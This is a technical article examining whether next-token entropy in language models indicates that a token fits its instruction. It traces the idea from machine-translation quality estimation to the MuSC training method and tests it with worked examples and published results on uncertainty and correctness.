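# Next-token entropy as a signal that a token fits its instruction

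## What next-token entropy measures and how it came to stand for instruction fit

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them or more. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Next-token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is low when one or two tokens have almost all of the probability, and high when the probability is divided fairly evenly among many tokens.

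Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can compute the entropy without human labels or a second model as judge, which makes it a tempting measure of quality. In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat it as a sign of whether a token fits the user's instruction, and they train chat models on that basis. The idea came from machine translation, where it had a different meaning.

### From a prompt to a probability distribution

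Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Portugal is". The network turns it into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. The software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

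The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of single steps. In the notation of *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), with $x$ for the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_N$ for the tokens of the response:

$$P(y_{1:N}\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Every factor depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. If the response has already departed from the instruction, the next-token distribution covers continuations of that text.

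### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, $-\ln p$, so a rare token has high surprisal and a near-certain one has almost none. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that could come next, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains it:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\,\ln p_{t,j}$$

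Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to $\ln V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, which is about 11.5 nats when $V$ is 100,000.

Suppose only four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03 nats, and the three unlikely ones together contribute 0.03 × 4.61, or about 0.14 nats. The entropy is about 0.17 nats. If all four tokens have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. The exponential of the entropy gives a rough count of the plausible tokens, which is about 1.2 for the first distribution and exactly 4 for the second.

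Suppose the software draws one of the 1% tokens. That token's surprisal is 4.61 nats, against 0.03 for the likely one, but the entropy at that position is still 0.17 nats. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, makes the same point about what it calls "token entropy". This entropy belongs to the distribution at a position, so the same word can have different values at two places in one response.

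Psycholinguists rely on this difference too. Entropy can affect a reader before the next word appears, while surprisal depends on the word itself, so *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) treats entropy's effects on reading as anticipatory and surprisal's as responsive. In fine-tuning, where the training data supply the right token, *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) uses that token's probability to measure how well the model matches the task. It uses entropy only to measure uncertainty about what could plausibly follow. A filler such as "umm" can occur at a high-entropy position and carry almost no meaning.

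Next-token entropy does not indicate which token the model produced, so a claim that low entropy marks a fitting token can only be about what the model usually produces at low-entropy positions.

Entropy also depends on the sampling settings. Doubling the temperature in the four-token example changes the probabilities to about 0.77 and three times 0.08, which raises the entropy from 0.17 to 0.80 nats even though the tokens stay in the same order. Some researchers discard unlikely tokens and rescale the rest before they compute entropy, as *LLM Probability Concentration* does. In the example, dropping every token below 2% would leave a single token and an entropy of zero. Entropy values from two papers are comparable only if both papers treat the distribution the same way.

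Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, generated at a temperature of 1 in response to competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at only a fifth.

Many studies reduce a response to one number by averaging the entropy over its $N$ positions:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t$$

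The average hides where the uncertainty was. Nine positions at zero and one at 1.39 nats give the same average, 0.14, as ten positions that all sit at 0.14. Perplexity is a close relative that uses surprisal in place of entropy:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\right)$$

A response in which every token had a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity depends directly on which tokens are in the response, while average entropy depends on them only through the context they create for later tokens.

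### What counts as fitting an instruction

Instruction fit is the degree to which a token helps to satisfy the instruction, including each of its constraints. A constraint is a requirement that can be checked separately from the others. "Describe Lisbon in French, in under fifty words, without the word *ville*" has three: a language, a length and a banned word. An accurate, well-written paragraph in English breaks the first, while a paragraph that meets all three can still be false if, for example, it places Lisbon in Spain.

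Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define instruction following in much this way, as reading an open-ended instruction correctly and keeping to its stated requirements. They name factual correctness as a separate property, but their benchmark, LLMBar, separates the two less strictly. Each of its 419 pairs contains one answer that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. In 47 of those pairs, GPT-4 wrote the bad answer to look good while being unhelpful or incorrect.

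Zeng and colleagues separated fluency from fit more clearly in 134 of the pairs. They had a weaker model answer the instruction and took the other answer from a stronger source responding to a similar but different instruction, so the second answer was often polished but answered the wrong question. GPT-4, judging with a plain prompt, picked the right answer in 64.2% of these pairs, compared with 93.5% of the pairs from ordinary preference data. The drop is partly due to selection, because Zeng and colleagues kept the pairs that had misled judges based on ChatGPT, but it still shows that a capable judge can mistake polish for compliance.

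Other researchers ask people for two separate scores. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten annotators rated answers to 50 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check. They scored each answer 0 or 1 for task fidelity and 1 to 5 for text quality. The model's ordinary answers and those produced with the paper's method, DIRECTER, both averaged 4.36 on quality, while fidelity was 84.0% without DIRECTER and 85.9% with it. A gap of that size on 50 prompts is weak evidence for the method, but scoring fidelity and quality separately is the right way to test whether a signal tracks instruction fit or just good writing.

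Human preference is looser than either. People may prefer an answer because it is longer or friendlier, and they often disagree. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% between annotators on two common preference datasets, where chance would give 50%. On LLMBar, expert annotators agreed 94% of the time, but Zeng and colleagues had already removed the doubtful cases, so this figure does not settle whether instruction fit is objective in general. A survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), describes judgments of instruction fit as highly subjective and notes that many instructions carry implicit constraints. Instruction fit seems objective for some instructions and subjective for others, since two people can agree on whether a reply is in French but disagree on whether it is suitably formal.

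Uncertainty also has several sources. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) separates factual uncertainty, which concerns whether the content is true, from semantic uncertainty, which arises because a prompt allows many valid continuations. The study uses multiple-choice questions to suppress semantic uncertainty. In free text, a flat distribution could come from ignorance or from a wide choice of good words. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, treat whether the model is about to break a constraint as a separate question.

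### Terms for testing and for training

To test whether entropy tracks any of these properties, researchers need labeled outputs and a measure of how well entropy matches the labels. One such measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a score ranks a random good output above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Two good answers and three bad ones make six good-bad pairs, and a score that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of about 0.83. When the score is entropy, lower values rank higher.

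A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated model can still rank its outputs well.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training follows, and includes instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Llama-2-13B is a pretrained model, and Llama-2-13B-Chat is its post-trained version. Preference training uses preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a fixed copy of the model as the baseline. Standard DPO gives every token the same token weight, a number that scales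 how much the token counts in the training loss.

### From translation quality to instruction fit

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to warn users about bad translations without training a separate model to find them. Neural translations can be fluent and still get the meaning wrong, so readers may not notice the errors. The simplest signal the researchers took from the translation model was the average log-probability of the words it produced. But softmax probabilities tend to be overconfident, and an unreliable translation can score well, so they also computed the entropy over the whole vocabulary at each step and averaged it over the sentence. They reasoned that when the distribution is concentrated, the generated word is likely to be correct, while in a nearly uniform distribution any word is about as likely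 as any other.

Four years later, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chat models in *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features*, which has the same first author as MuSC. They used the same averaged entropy to grade whole responses from Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and compared the results with grades from GPT-4. They acknowledged that human evaluators would have made the test more credible. As future work, they suggested using a model's self-evaluation to select data for reward modelling. MuSC took a related step in 2025 by using entropy in preference training, citing Fomicheva and colleagues for what low entropy means.

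The wording stayed close throughout, which makes the changes easy to miss:

| Source | If the distribution is concentrated | If it is flat | Entropy computed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomicheva and colleagues, 2020 | "the generated target word is likely to be correct" | "the quality of the resulting translation is expected to be low" | a sentence, as an average |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | "the response is more likely to be accurate" | "the quality of the resulting response is expected to be low" | a response, as an average |
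| Huang and colleagues, 2025 (MuSC) | "the token is more likely to be aligned with the instruction" | "the resulting token is expected to be misaligned" | a single token |

In 2020, professional translators judged what was "correct" by rating each translated sentence from 0 to 100. Scores up to 10 meant an incorrect translation, scores from 51 to 69 meant an understandable one with typos or grammatical errors, and scores from 90 upwards meant a perfect one. The scale combines meaning and grammar. It doesn't measure instruction fit, because the task was always to translate a sentence. The correlations that Fomicheva and colleagues found between entropy and these ratings are evidence about translation quality, but they don't show whether entropy can distinguish a constraint that was followed from one that was broken.

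The models also changed. Fomicheva and colleagues studied encoder-decoder systems trained only to translate, in which one part of the network encodes the source sentence and another generates the translation. MuSC's main experiments use LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, general chat models that have been through post-training. In 2024, Huang, Qu and colleagues had already found that the entropy of attention weights, which measures how widely the model draws on the words of its input, correlated poorly with the grades of chat responses, although it had been of some use in translation. They attributed this to differences between the two kinds of model. Softmax entropy did better in their tests, though again only as an average over a response.

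The step from sentences to single tokens has the least evidence behind it. Fomicheva and colleagues mention "the generated target word" only to explain the intuition for a sentence score. Their dataset had no word-level ratings, and in a footnote they call the extension to words straightforward and leave it for future work. A sentence average can follow quality reasonably well even if entropy is a poor guide to which word is wrong. In the paper that MuSC cites, they therefore did not test the claim for individual words or for instructions.

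Huang, Liu and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They note that other attributes, such as fluency, could also affect the entropy, so they do not use its raw value as a token weight. Instead, they divide the next-token entropy under one version of an instruction by the entropy at the same position under another version, where one of the two versions is missing some constraints. They call this step "calibration", although it does not involve matching probabilities to observed frequencies. The ratio is meant to cancel whatever affects both versions equally. They still rely on the assumption in the table, because they treat a token with lower entropy under the full instruction as a better fit for that instruction.

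## Does a concentrated distribution imply that the token fits? The argument tested

Huang and colleagues do not argue for their assumption at any length. Written out, the inference rests on two premises:

1. The instruction, with each of its constraints, shapes the model's distribution at the position in question.
2. The model gives more probability to tokens that comply than to tokens that don't.

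If both premises are true, a concentrated distribution should be concentrated on complying tokens, and low entropy would be a sign of compliance. MuSC's method also depends on a flat distribution being a sign of misfit, which doesn't follow from the premises. A model could put all of its probability on complying tokens and still divide it among hundreds of them.

### A banned word that stays likely

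Banning a single word cleanly tests the first premise, because the effect of the constraint appears directly in that word's probability. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) built 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and gave them to the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt appeared once on its own and once with an instruction not to use the natural answer. The ban failed more often when the word was more probable without it, rising from 5% of sampled answers when that probability was below 0.2 to 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

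Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model produced the forbidden word despite the ban when the software always took the most likely token. Of the 903 prompts in the top band, 438 failed. In those failures the forbidden word had an average probability of 0.94 without the ban and 0.86 with it, while in the successes the ban cut it from 0.93 to 0.22. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure. The failures are still a problem for inferring fit from low entropy, because the likely token is the forbidden one, and a distribution with 0.86 on one token and 0.14 on another has an entropy of only 0.40 nats. This entropy figure is only indicative, since Rana measured the word's probability rather than entropy and averaged it over prompts.

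The model's attention to the forbidden word inside the instruction was almost the same in failures (0.011) as in successes (0.012), so it had not simply ignored the ban. In 27% of failures, the ban raised the word's probability. The first premise can therefore hold, in that the constraint changes the distribution, even when the change makes the forbidden word more likely. These results come from one model and one-word answers, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but a few such cases are enough to show that concentration doesn't guarantee compliance.

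### One score for every token at a position

Entropy is the same whichever token follows, so it can't rank the candidates at a single position. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* gives an example in which "The answer is, umm essentially" continues with 5 in one case and 6 in the other, and both answers get the same entropy. Using entropy to rank good tokens above bad ones at that position would give an AUROC of 0.5.

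A defender of the method could reply that unlikely tokens seldom appear at low-entropy positions. That is true, and there is a bound on how often they can. As an average of surprisals, entropy can't be lower than the surprisal of the most likely token, so

$$H \ge -\ln p_{\max}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_{\max} \ge e^{-H}$$

At an entropy of 0.17 nats, the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.84, so the model will usually produce it.

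The reply is weaker for training because the rare exceptions may be the errors that matter most, which is why *Probability-Entropy Calibration* puts extra weight on mistakes at low-entropy positions. MuSC's method also computes entropy for each response under an instruction other than the one that produced it, and the bound doesn't limit how often unlikely tokens appear in such text. For example, a response might begin with "Bonjour" because the user asked for French. If the software removes that request and runs the model again, "Bonjour" may have very little probability, and low entropy at that position would reflect near-certainty about "Hello".

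### Low entropy with violations, high entropy without them

Suppose the instruction is "Name a fruit without the letter e", and suppose for simplicity that every fruit is one token. A model that gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 and "kiwi" a probability of 0.1 has an entropy of

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

and 90% of its answers break the constraint. A second model gives one eighth each to kiwi, mango, banana, plum, fig, papaya, apricot and guava. Its entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08 nats, and none of its answers break the constraint. Anyone who preferred low entropy would choose the wrong model.

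No entropy threshold would fix this, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens have them. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that "kiwi" had 0.9 and "apple" 0.1, the entropy would still be 0.33 nats, but compliance would rise from 10% to 90%.

Entropy also discards information about the shape of a distribution. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) calls it "a lossy descriptor" and shows two distributions that have the same entropy but look very different. One is produced by Llama3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, after the words "I love", and the other was found by searching for a distribution with that entropy. In the fruit example, even the full shape would not help, because the good and bad versions have the same shape. They differ in which fruit has the 0.9 probability, and using that difference to tell them apart requires knowing which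 fruits contain an e.

Some constraints don't apply to any single token. In a reply that must stay under fifty words, the thirtieth word neither meets the limit nor breaks it. Almost any word could come next, so high entropy at that point would be normal.

### Ignorance and a wide choice

The fruit example mixes two kinds of uncertainty that researchers usually separate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the process that generates the data. For example, more data would not help anyone predict a fair coin correctly more than 50% of the time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

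Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, apply the distinction to questions with several right answers. Doubt between two right answers is aleatoric in their scheme, while doubt between a right answer and a wrong one is epistemic. They show that entropy divides exactly into the two parts:

$$H = H_{\text{epistemic}} + P(\text{correct}) \times H_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

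The epistemic part is the entropy that remains after merging all the correct answers into a single outcome. The aleatoric part is the entropy among the correct answers alone, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. With the eight valid fruits, merging leaves one outcome with a probability of 1, so the epistemic part is zero and all 2.08 nats are aleatoric. With "apple" and "kiwi", only one answer is correct, so the aleatoric part is zero and all 0.33 nats are epistemic.

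Using only the epistemic part would avoid penalizing a model for having many good answers to choose from, but it wouldn't detect confident errors. If the probability of "apple" rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the epistemic entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.06 nats while compliance drops to 1%. The calculation also requires someone to label the correct answers, so a training method meant to work without labels can't use it. Liu and colleagues had these labels because they built each question from two true and two false descriptions of an image that people had already checked.

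*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) replaces the labels with a larger model. If the larger model is confident about a token and the smaller one is not, the smaller model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If both are uncertain, the uncertainty counts as roughly aleatoric, although this group also includes tokens about which the larger model lacks knowledge. The method only sorts cases in which the smaller model is uncertain, so it doesn't address cases in which that model is confident but wrong.

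Confident errors do occur. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a question that a model answered five times, wrong in the same way each time. The entropy over the answers' meanings was zero, so a user relying on it would have trusted them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and examined the 5% of cases with the lowest aleatoric scores. Some of those answers were still wrong, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty was significantly higher for them than for the right answers. A second signal can therefore sometimes catch confident errors.

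### When wordings compete for probability

Even a question with a single right answer can produce a flat distribution, because several wordings of that answer share its probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model assigns probability to every possible string, including unlisted ones such as "bathtub". Because "bathtub" is a good answer and a much more common word than "whirlpool bath", it takes probability that the listed answer would otherwise have had. A worse option can then rank higher. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first once they replaced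 "USA" with "U.S. of A."

The same competition inflates next-token entropy. If a model puts all its probability on one answer but divides it evenly among four wordings with different first tokens, the entropy is 1.39 nats. Similar splits are common in ordinary prose, for example between "essentially" and "basically".

As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues divided the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This favours options that the question makes more likely over options that are common anyway. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose on two multiple-choice tests, from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

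Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, questioned whether competition between wordings explains such gains. Unlisted wordings can have only the probability left over from the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach 0.45, still below 0.55. When they listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions on each of three datasets.

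A fixed answer format can therefore remove most of the inflation, but it doesn't make the answers right. Listing the options put much more probability on them, but it substantially lowered accuracy for two models without instruction tuning, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. The total probability on the listed options directly measures compliance with the requirement to pick one of them. Wiegreffe and colleagues could compute it because they had the complete list of permitted answers, which nobody has for a constraint such as "be polite".

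### Calibration about words and calibration about compliance

Good calibration does not establish the second premise. Pretrained models are well calibrated in the sense that their token probabilities tend to match how often the tokens occur in text, as *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* notes. But if nine out of ten people asked for a fruit without an e had carelessly written "apple", a model perfectly calibrated on their answers would give "apple" a probability of 0.9. Its entropy would be low, and it would usually violate the constraint.

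Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, treat calibration as relative to how responses are sorted into classes, so a model can be calibrated for one sorting and not for another. They sorted answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. For each question they sampled many answers, took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and compared this with how often the answers were right.

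They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models and pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning first were not.

Nakkiran and colleagues trace the good results to the pretraining loss. A model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70% could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. This explanation requires that the model can predict the likely meaning of its answer before it starts writing, which is harder if a long chain of reasoning comes first. It also concerns models trained only to predict text, whereas MuSC starts from post-trained models, for which the evidence of calibration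 is weakest. The experiments scored answers for correctness, so they do not show whether even a pretrained model is calibrated about meeting constraints.

### Comparing two instructions

To define MuSC's entropy ratio exactly, let $P$ be the next-token distribution with the constraint and $Q$ the distribution at the same position without it, after the same earlier tokens. For a token in the chosen response, the ratio is

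$$R = \frac{H(P)}{H(Q)}$$

and a ratio below 1 means that the constraint made the distribution more concentrated. There are at least two other ways to compare $P$ and $Q$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the quantity behind Holtzman and colleagues' remedy. Applied to a constraint, it measures how much the constraint raised or lowered the probability of one particular token $y$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y) = \ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

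Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the whole distribution moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is the average PMI of tokens drawn from $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the constraint is "reply in French" and only two tokens are possible. With the constraint, "Bonjour" has a probability of 0.9 and "Hello" 0.1. Without it, the probabilities are reversed. The constraint raises the probability of "Bonjour" from 0.1 to 0.9, but both distributions have an entropy of 0.33 nats, so their ratio is 1 and shows no effect. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. The PMI of "Bonjour" is ln 9, or about 2.20, and that of "Hello" is −2.20.

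| Measure | Value if the token is "Bonjour" | Value if the token is "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy ratio | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 1.76 nats | 1.76 nats |
| PMI | 2.20 nats | −2.20 nats |

The ratio can also suggest a poor fit when the token fits well. Suppose that a model asked to name a fruit gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 and "kiwi" 0.1, and that adding "without the letter e" spreads the probability evenly over eight valid fruits. Every answer the model can now give satisfies the constraint, but the entropy has risen from 0.33 to 2.08 nats. The ratio is therefore about 6.4, which suggests a poor fit under MuSC's interpretation. Any constraint that rules out an obvious answer and leaves many less obvious ones can have this effect.

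The ratio also exaggerates changes between very small entropies. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 nats is negligible, but it doubles the ratio. Huang and colleagues limit this effect by capping the ratio at 2.

PMI does better on the French example because it depends on the token, but it measures a constraint's influence, not compliance. At the average probabilities in Rana's high-pressure prompts, the PMI of the forbidden word is about −1.44 in successes and −0.09 in failures, so it has the right sign and is larger in magnitude where the ban worked. But when a ban makes the forbidden word more likely, that word's PMI is positive, which counts in favour of a violation. This happened in 170 of Rana's 624 failures and in about 240 of the 1,876 successes. Prompts where the forbidden word's probability rose therefore failed about 41% of the time, against 25% for all prompts, so a rise is a useful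 warning sign but far from conclusive.

KL divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a constraint that worked from one that backfired. PMI and KL divergence also miss constraints that the model would have met anyway. If a user writes in English and asks for a reply in English, "Hello" may have a probability of 0.99 with or without the request. Both measures are then close to zero, although the token fits the request.

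Huang and colleagues tried PMI and KL divergence as token weights and preferred entropy based on their training results. Those results may be a reason to use the ratio in training, but they don't show that it identifies the tokens that fit the instruction.

### Where the inference does hold

Low entropy is good evidence of compliance if there is independent reason to think that the most likely token complies. That token has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, so at an entropy of 0.05 nats, sampling will select it at least 95% of the time, even if it violates the constraint. Someone therefore has to check the token first, and entropy then indicates how often sampling will depart from it.

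Calibration can take the place of that check when a single token contains the whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues give true-or-false and multiple-choice questions as examples. Only one answer is right, and it has no alternative wordings to divide its probability. If the model is calibrated on such questions, a high probability for one answer is good evidence that it is right. A flat distribution over four options is also informative, because it means a sampled answer will be wrong three times in four on average.

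*Semantic Energy* sets out much stricter conditions for entropy to represent uncertainty accurately in free text. The training data would have to match the real distribution of responses, and the model would have to reproduce the training data exactly. No real model fully meets these conditions, but some tasks come closer than others. In translation, the source sentence determines most of the meaning, and nearly every training example follows the only instruction, which is to translate. This may partly explain why Fomicheva and colleagues found entropy somewhat useful. A chat model must handle combinations of constraints that may be rare in its training data, and the most common continuation may be the one the user has asked it to avoid.

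## Entropy compared with human ratings and correct answers

Translation is a favourable test for entropy because it comes close to the conditions under which the signal should work. Later studies of chat and reasoning models compared entropy with whether answers were correct, instead of with human ratings. How good the signal looks in these studies depends largely on which answers they compare.

### Translation quality in 2020

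Fomicheva and colleagues trained a translation system for each of six language pairs, ran it on sentences from Wikipedia and tested their scores on 1,000 sentences per pair. Six professional translators from two companies rated each test translation on the 0-to-100 scale. Some translators are stricter than others, so the researchers expressed each rating relative to the average of the translator who gave it before combining the six ratings.

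They then computed the Pearson correlation between the ratings and each score. The correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in ratings that the score accounts for. In the table, a positive figure for entropy means that lower entropy went with better ratings.

| Language pair | Mean rating | Average entropy | Average log-probability | Log-probability with dropout | Similarity with dropout |
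|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala to English | 51.4 | 0.457 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.513 |
| Nepali to English | 37.7 | 0.528 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| Estonian to English | 64.4 | 0.421 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Romanian to English | 68.8 | 0.613 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.669 |
| English to German | 84.8 | 0.147 | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.172 |
| English to Chinese | 67.0 | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

Entropy accounts for about 38% of the variation in the Romanian ratings and 2% in the German ones. It beat the plain average log-probability only for Sinhala and Nepali, the two pairs with the least training data.

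The last two columns come from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network. Fomicheva and colleagues ran each sentence through 30 copies of the network altered this way. One score averages the log-probability that the copies assign to the original translation. The other measures how similar the copies' own translations are to one another. Both scores beat entropy for every language pair. For a good translation, the copies produced paraphrases. But when an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika came out as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri", the copies' versions included a silver bullet, a penny and a coffin.

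The German correlation is low mainly because the translations varied little in quality. Half of them had ratings between 80.7 and 92.7, a 12-point range, while two translators rating the same sentence differed by 13.7 points on average. Even a model that the researchers trained on thousands of rated translations reached a correlation of only 0.273. The German result is therefore weak evidence either way about whether entropy can detect a bad translation, since the sample contained few of them. Variation in quality doesn't explain every result, because the Sinhala ratings were more spread out than the Romanian ones but the correlation was lower. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on little data gives less reliable probabilities.

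They also tested whether the Estonian system became less confident on unfamiliar text. They compared sentences from the same sources as its training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences that differed most from that data. The average log-probability was almost the same, at -0.440 for the familiar sentences and -0.445 for the unfamiliar ones. With dropout, it fell from -0.592 to -0.685, which was statistically significant. The test didn't use entropy, but entropy is calculated from the same softmax probabilities, so the tiny change without dropout is a reason for caution about both measures.

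Research on next-token entropy has since spread from translation to general language models, where researchers usually compare it with whether an answer is correct. The earlier idea of comparing several outputs continues in a measure called semantic entropy.

### Right and wrong answers

In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) used AUROC to measure how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones on MMLU-Pro. This benchmark has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options. The models answered with the number of an option, so each answer was one or two tokens long. A larger model sorted the questions by how many steps of reasoning they required.

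| Model | All questions | Biology | Mathematics | Law | Few steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Phi-4 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The choice of model matters at least as much as the subject. Entropy predicts whether an answer is correct fairly well for Qwen 72B but is close to useless for Mistral, whose AUROC fell to 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering. In those subjects, Mistral's wrong answers tended to have slightly lower entropy than its right ones.

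For every model, the signal was weaker on questions that required more reasoning. This may be partly because the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. Sychev and colleagues suggest that measuring entropy after the models have reasoned could help. They also found that all four models were substantially overconfident at low entropy.

In longer answers, much of the entropy comes from the choice between wordings. Semantic entropy tries to remove that part. The user samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups them by meaning, usually by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. The entropy is then computed over the groups:

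$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If seven of ten answers are Paris and three are Lyon, the semantic entropy is about 0.61 nats, however they are worded. If all ten are Paris, it is zero.

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as sampling one, so researchers have looked for ways to get as much information from a single answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares the token entropies of a new answer with those of answers known to be right. The method finds the fraction of these reference values that are below the new answer's average entropy and the fraction that are below its highest entropy, then takes the geometric mean of the two. If the average is higher than 60% of the reference values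 and the highest is above 99% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or about 0.77.

Including the highest value in the score helps catch answers that are very uncertain at only one point. Villani and colleagues report that, across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples. The score requires a set of reference answers, preferably with a judge to remove the false ones.

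### When every sample gives the same answer

Semantic entropy depends on a model giving different answers when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested whether post-trained models still do this. For each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, Liu sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B and grouped them by overlapping character pairs. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Grouping by sentence embeddings, which reflect meaning more closely, raised the share to 79%.

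Liu calls this response homogenization. When there is only one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.500. Token entropy still varies from question to question, and its AUROC on the 40% of questions with only one group was 0.603.

That is better than guessing, but not by much. On all 790 questions the results were:

| Score | AUROC | Answers generated |
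|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.599 | 1 |
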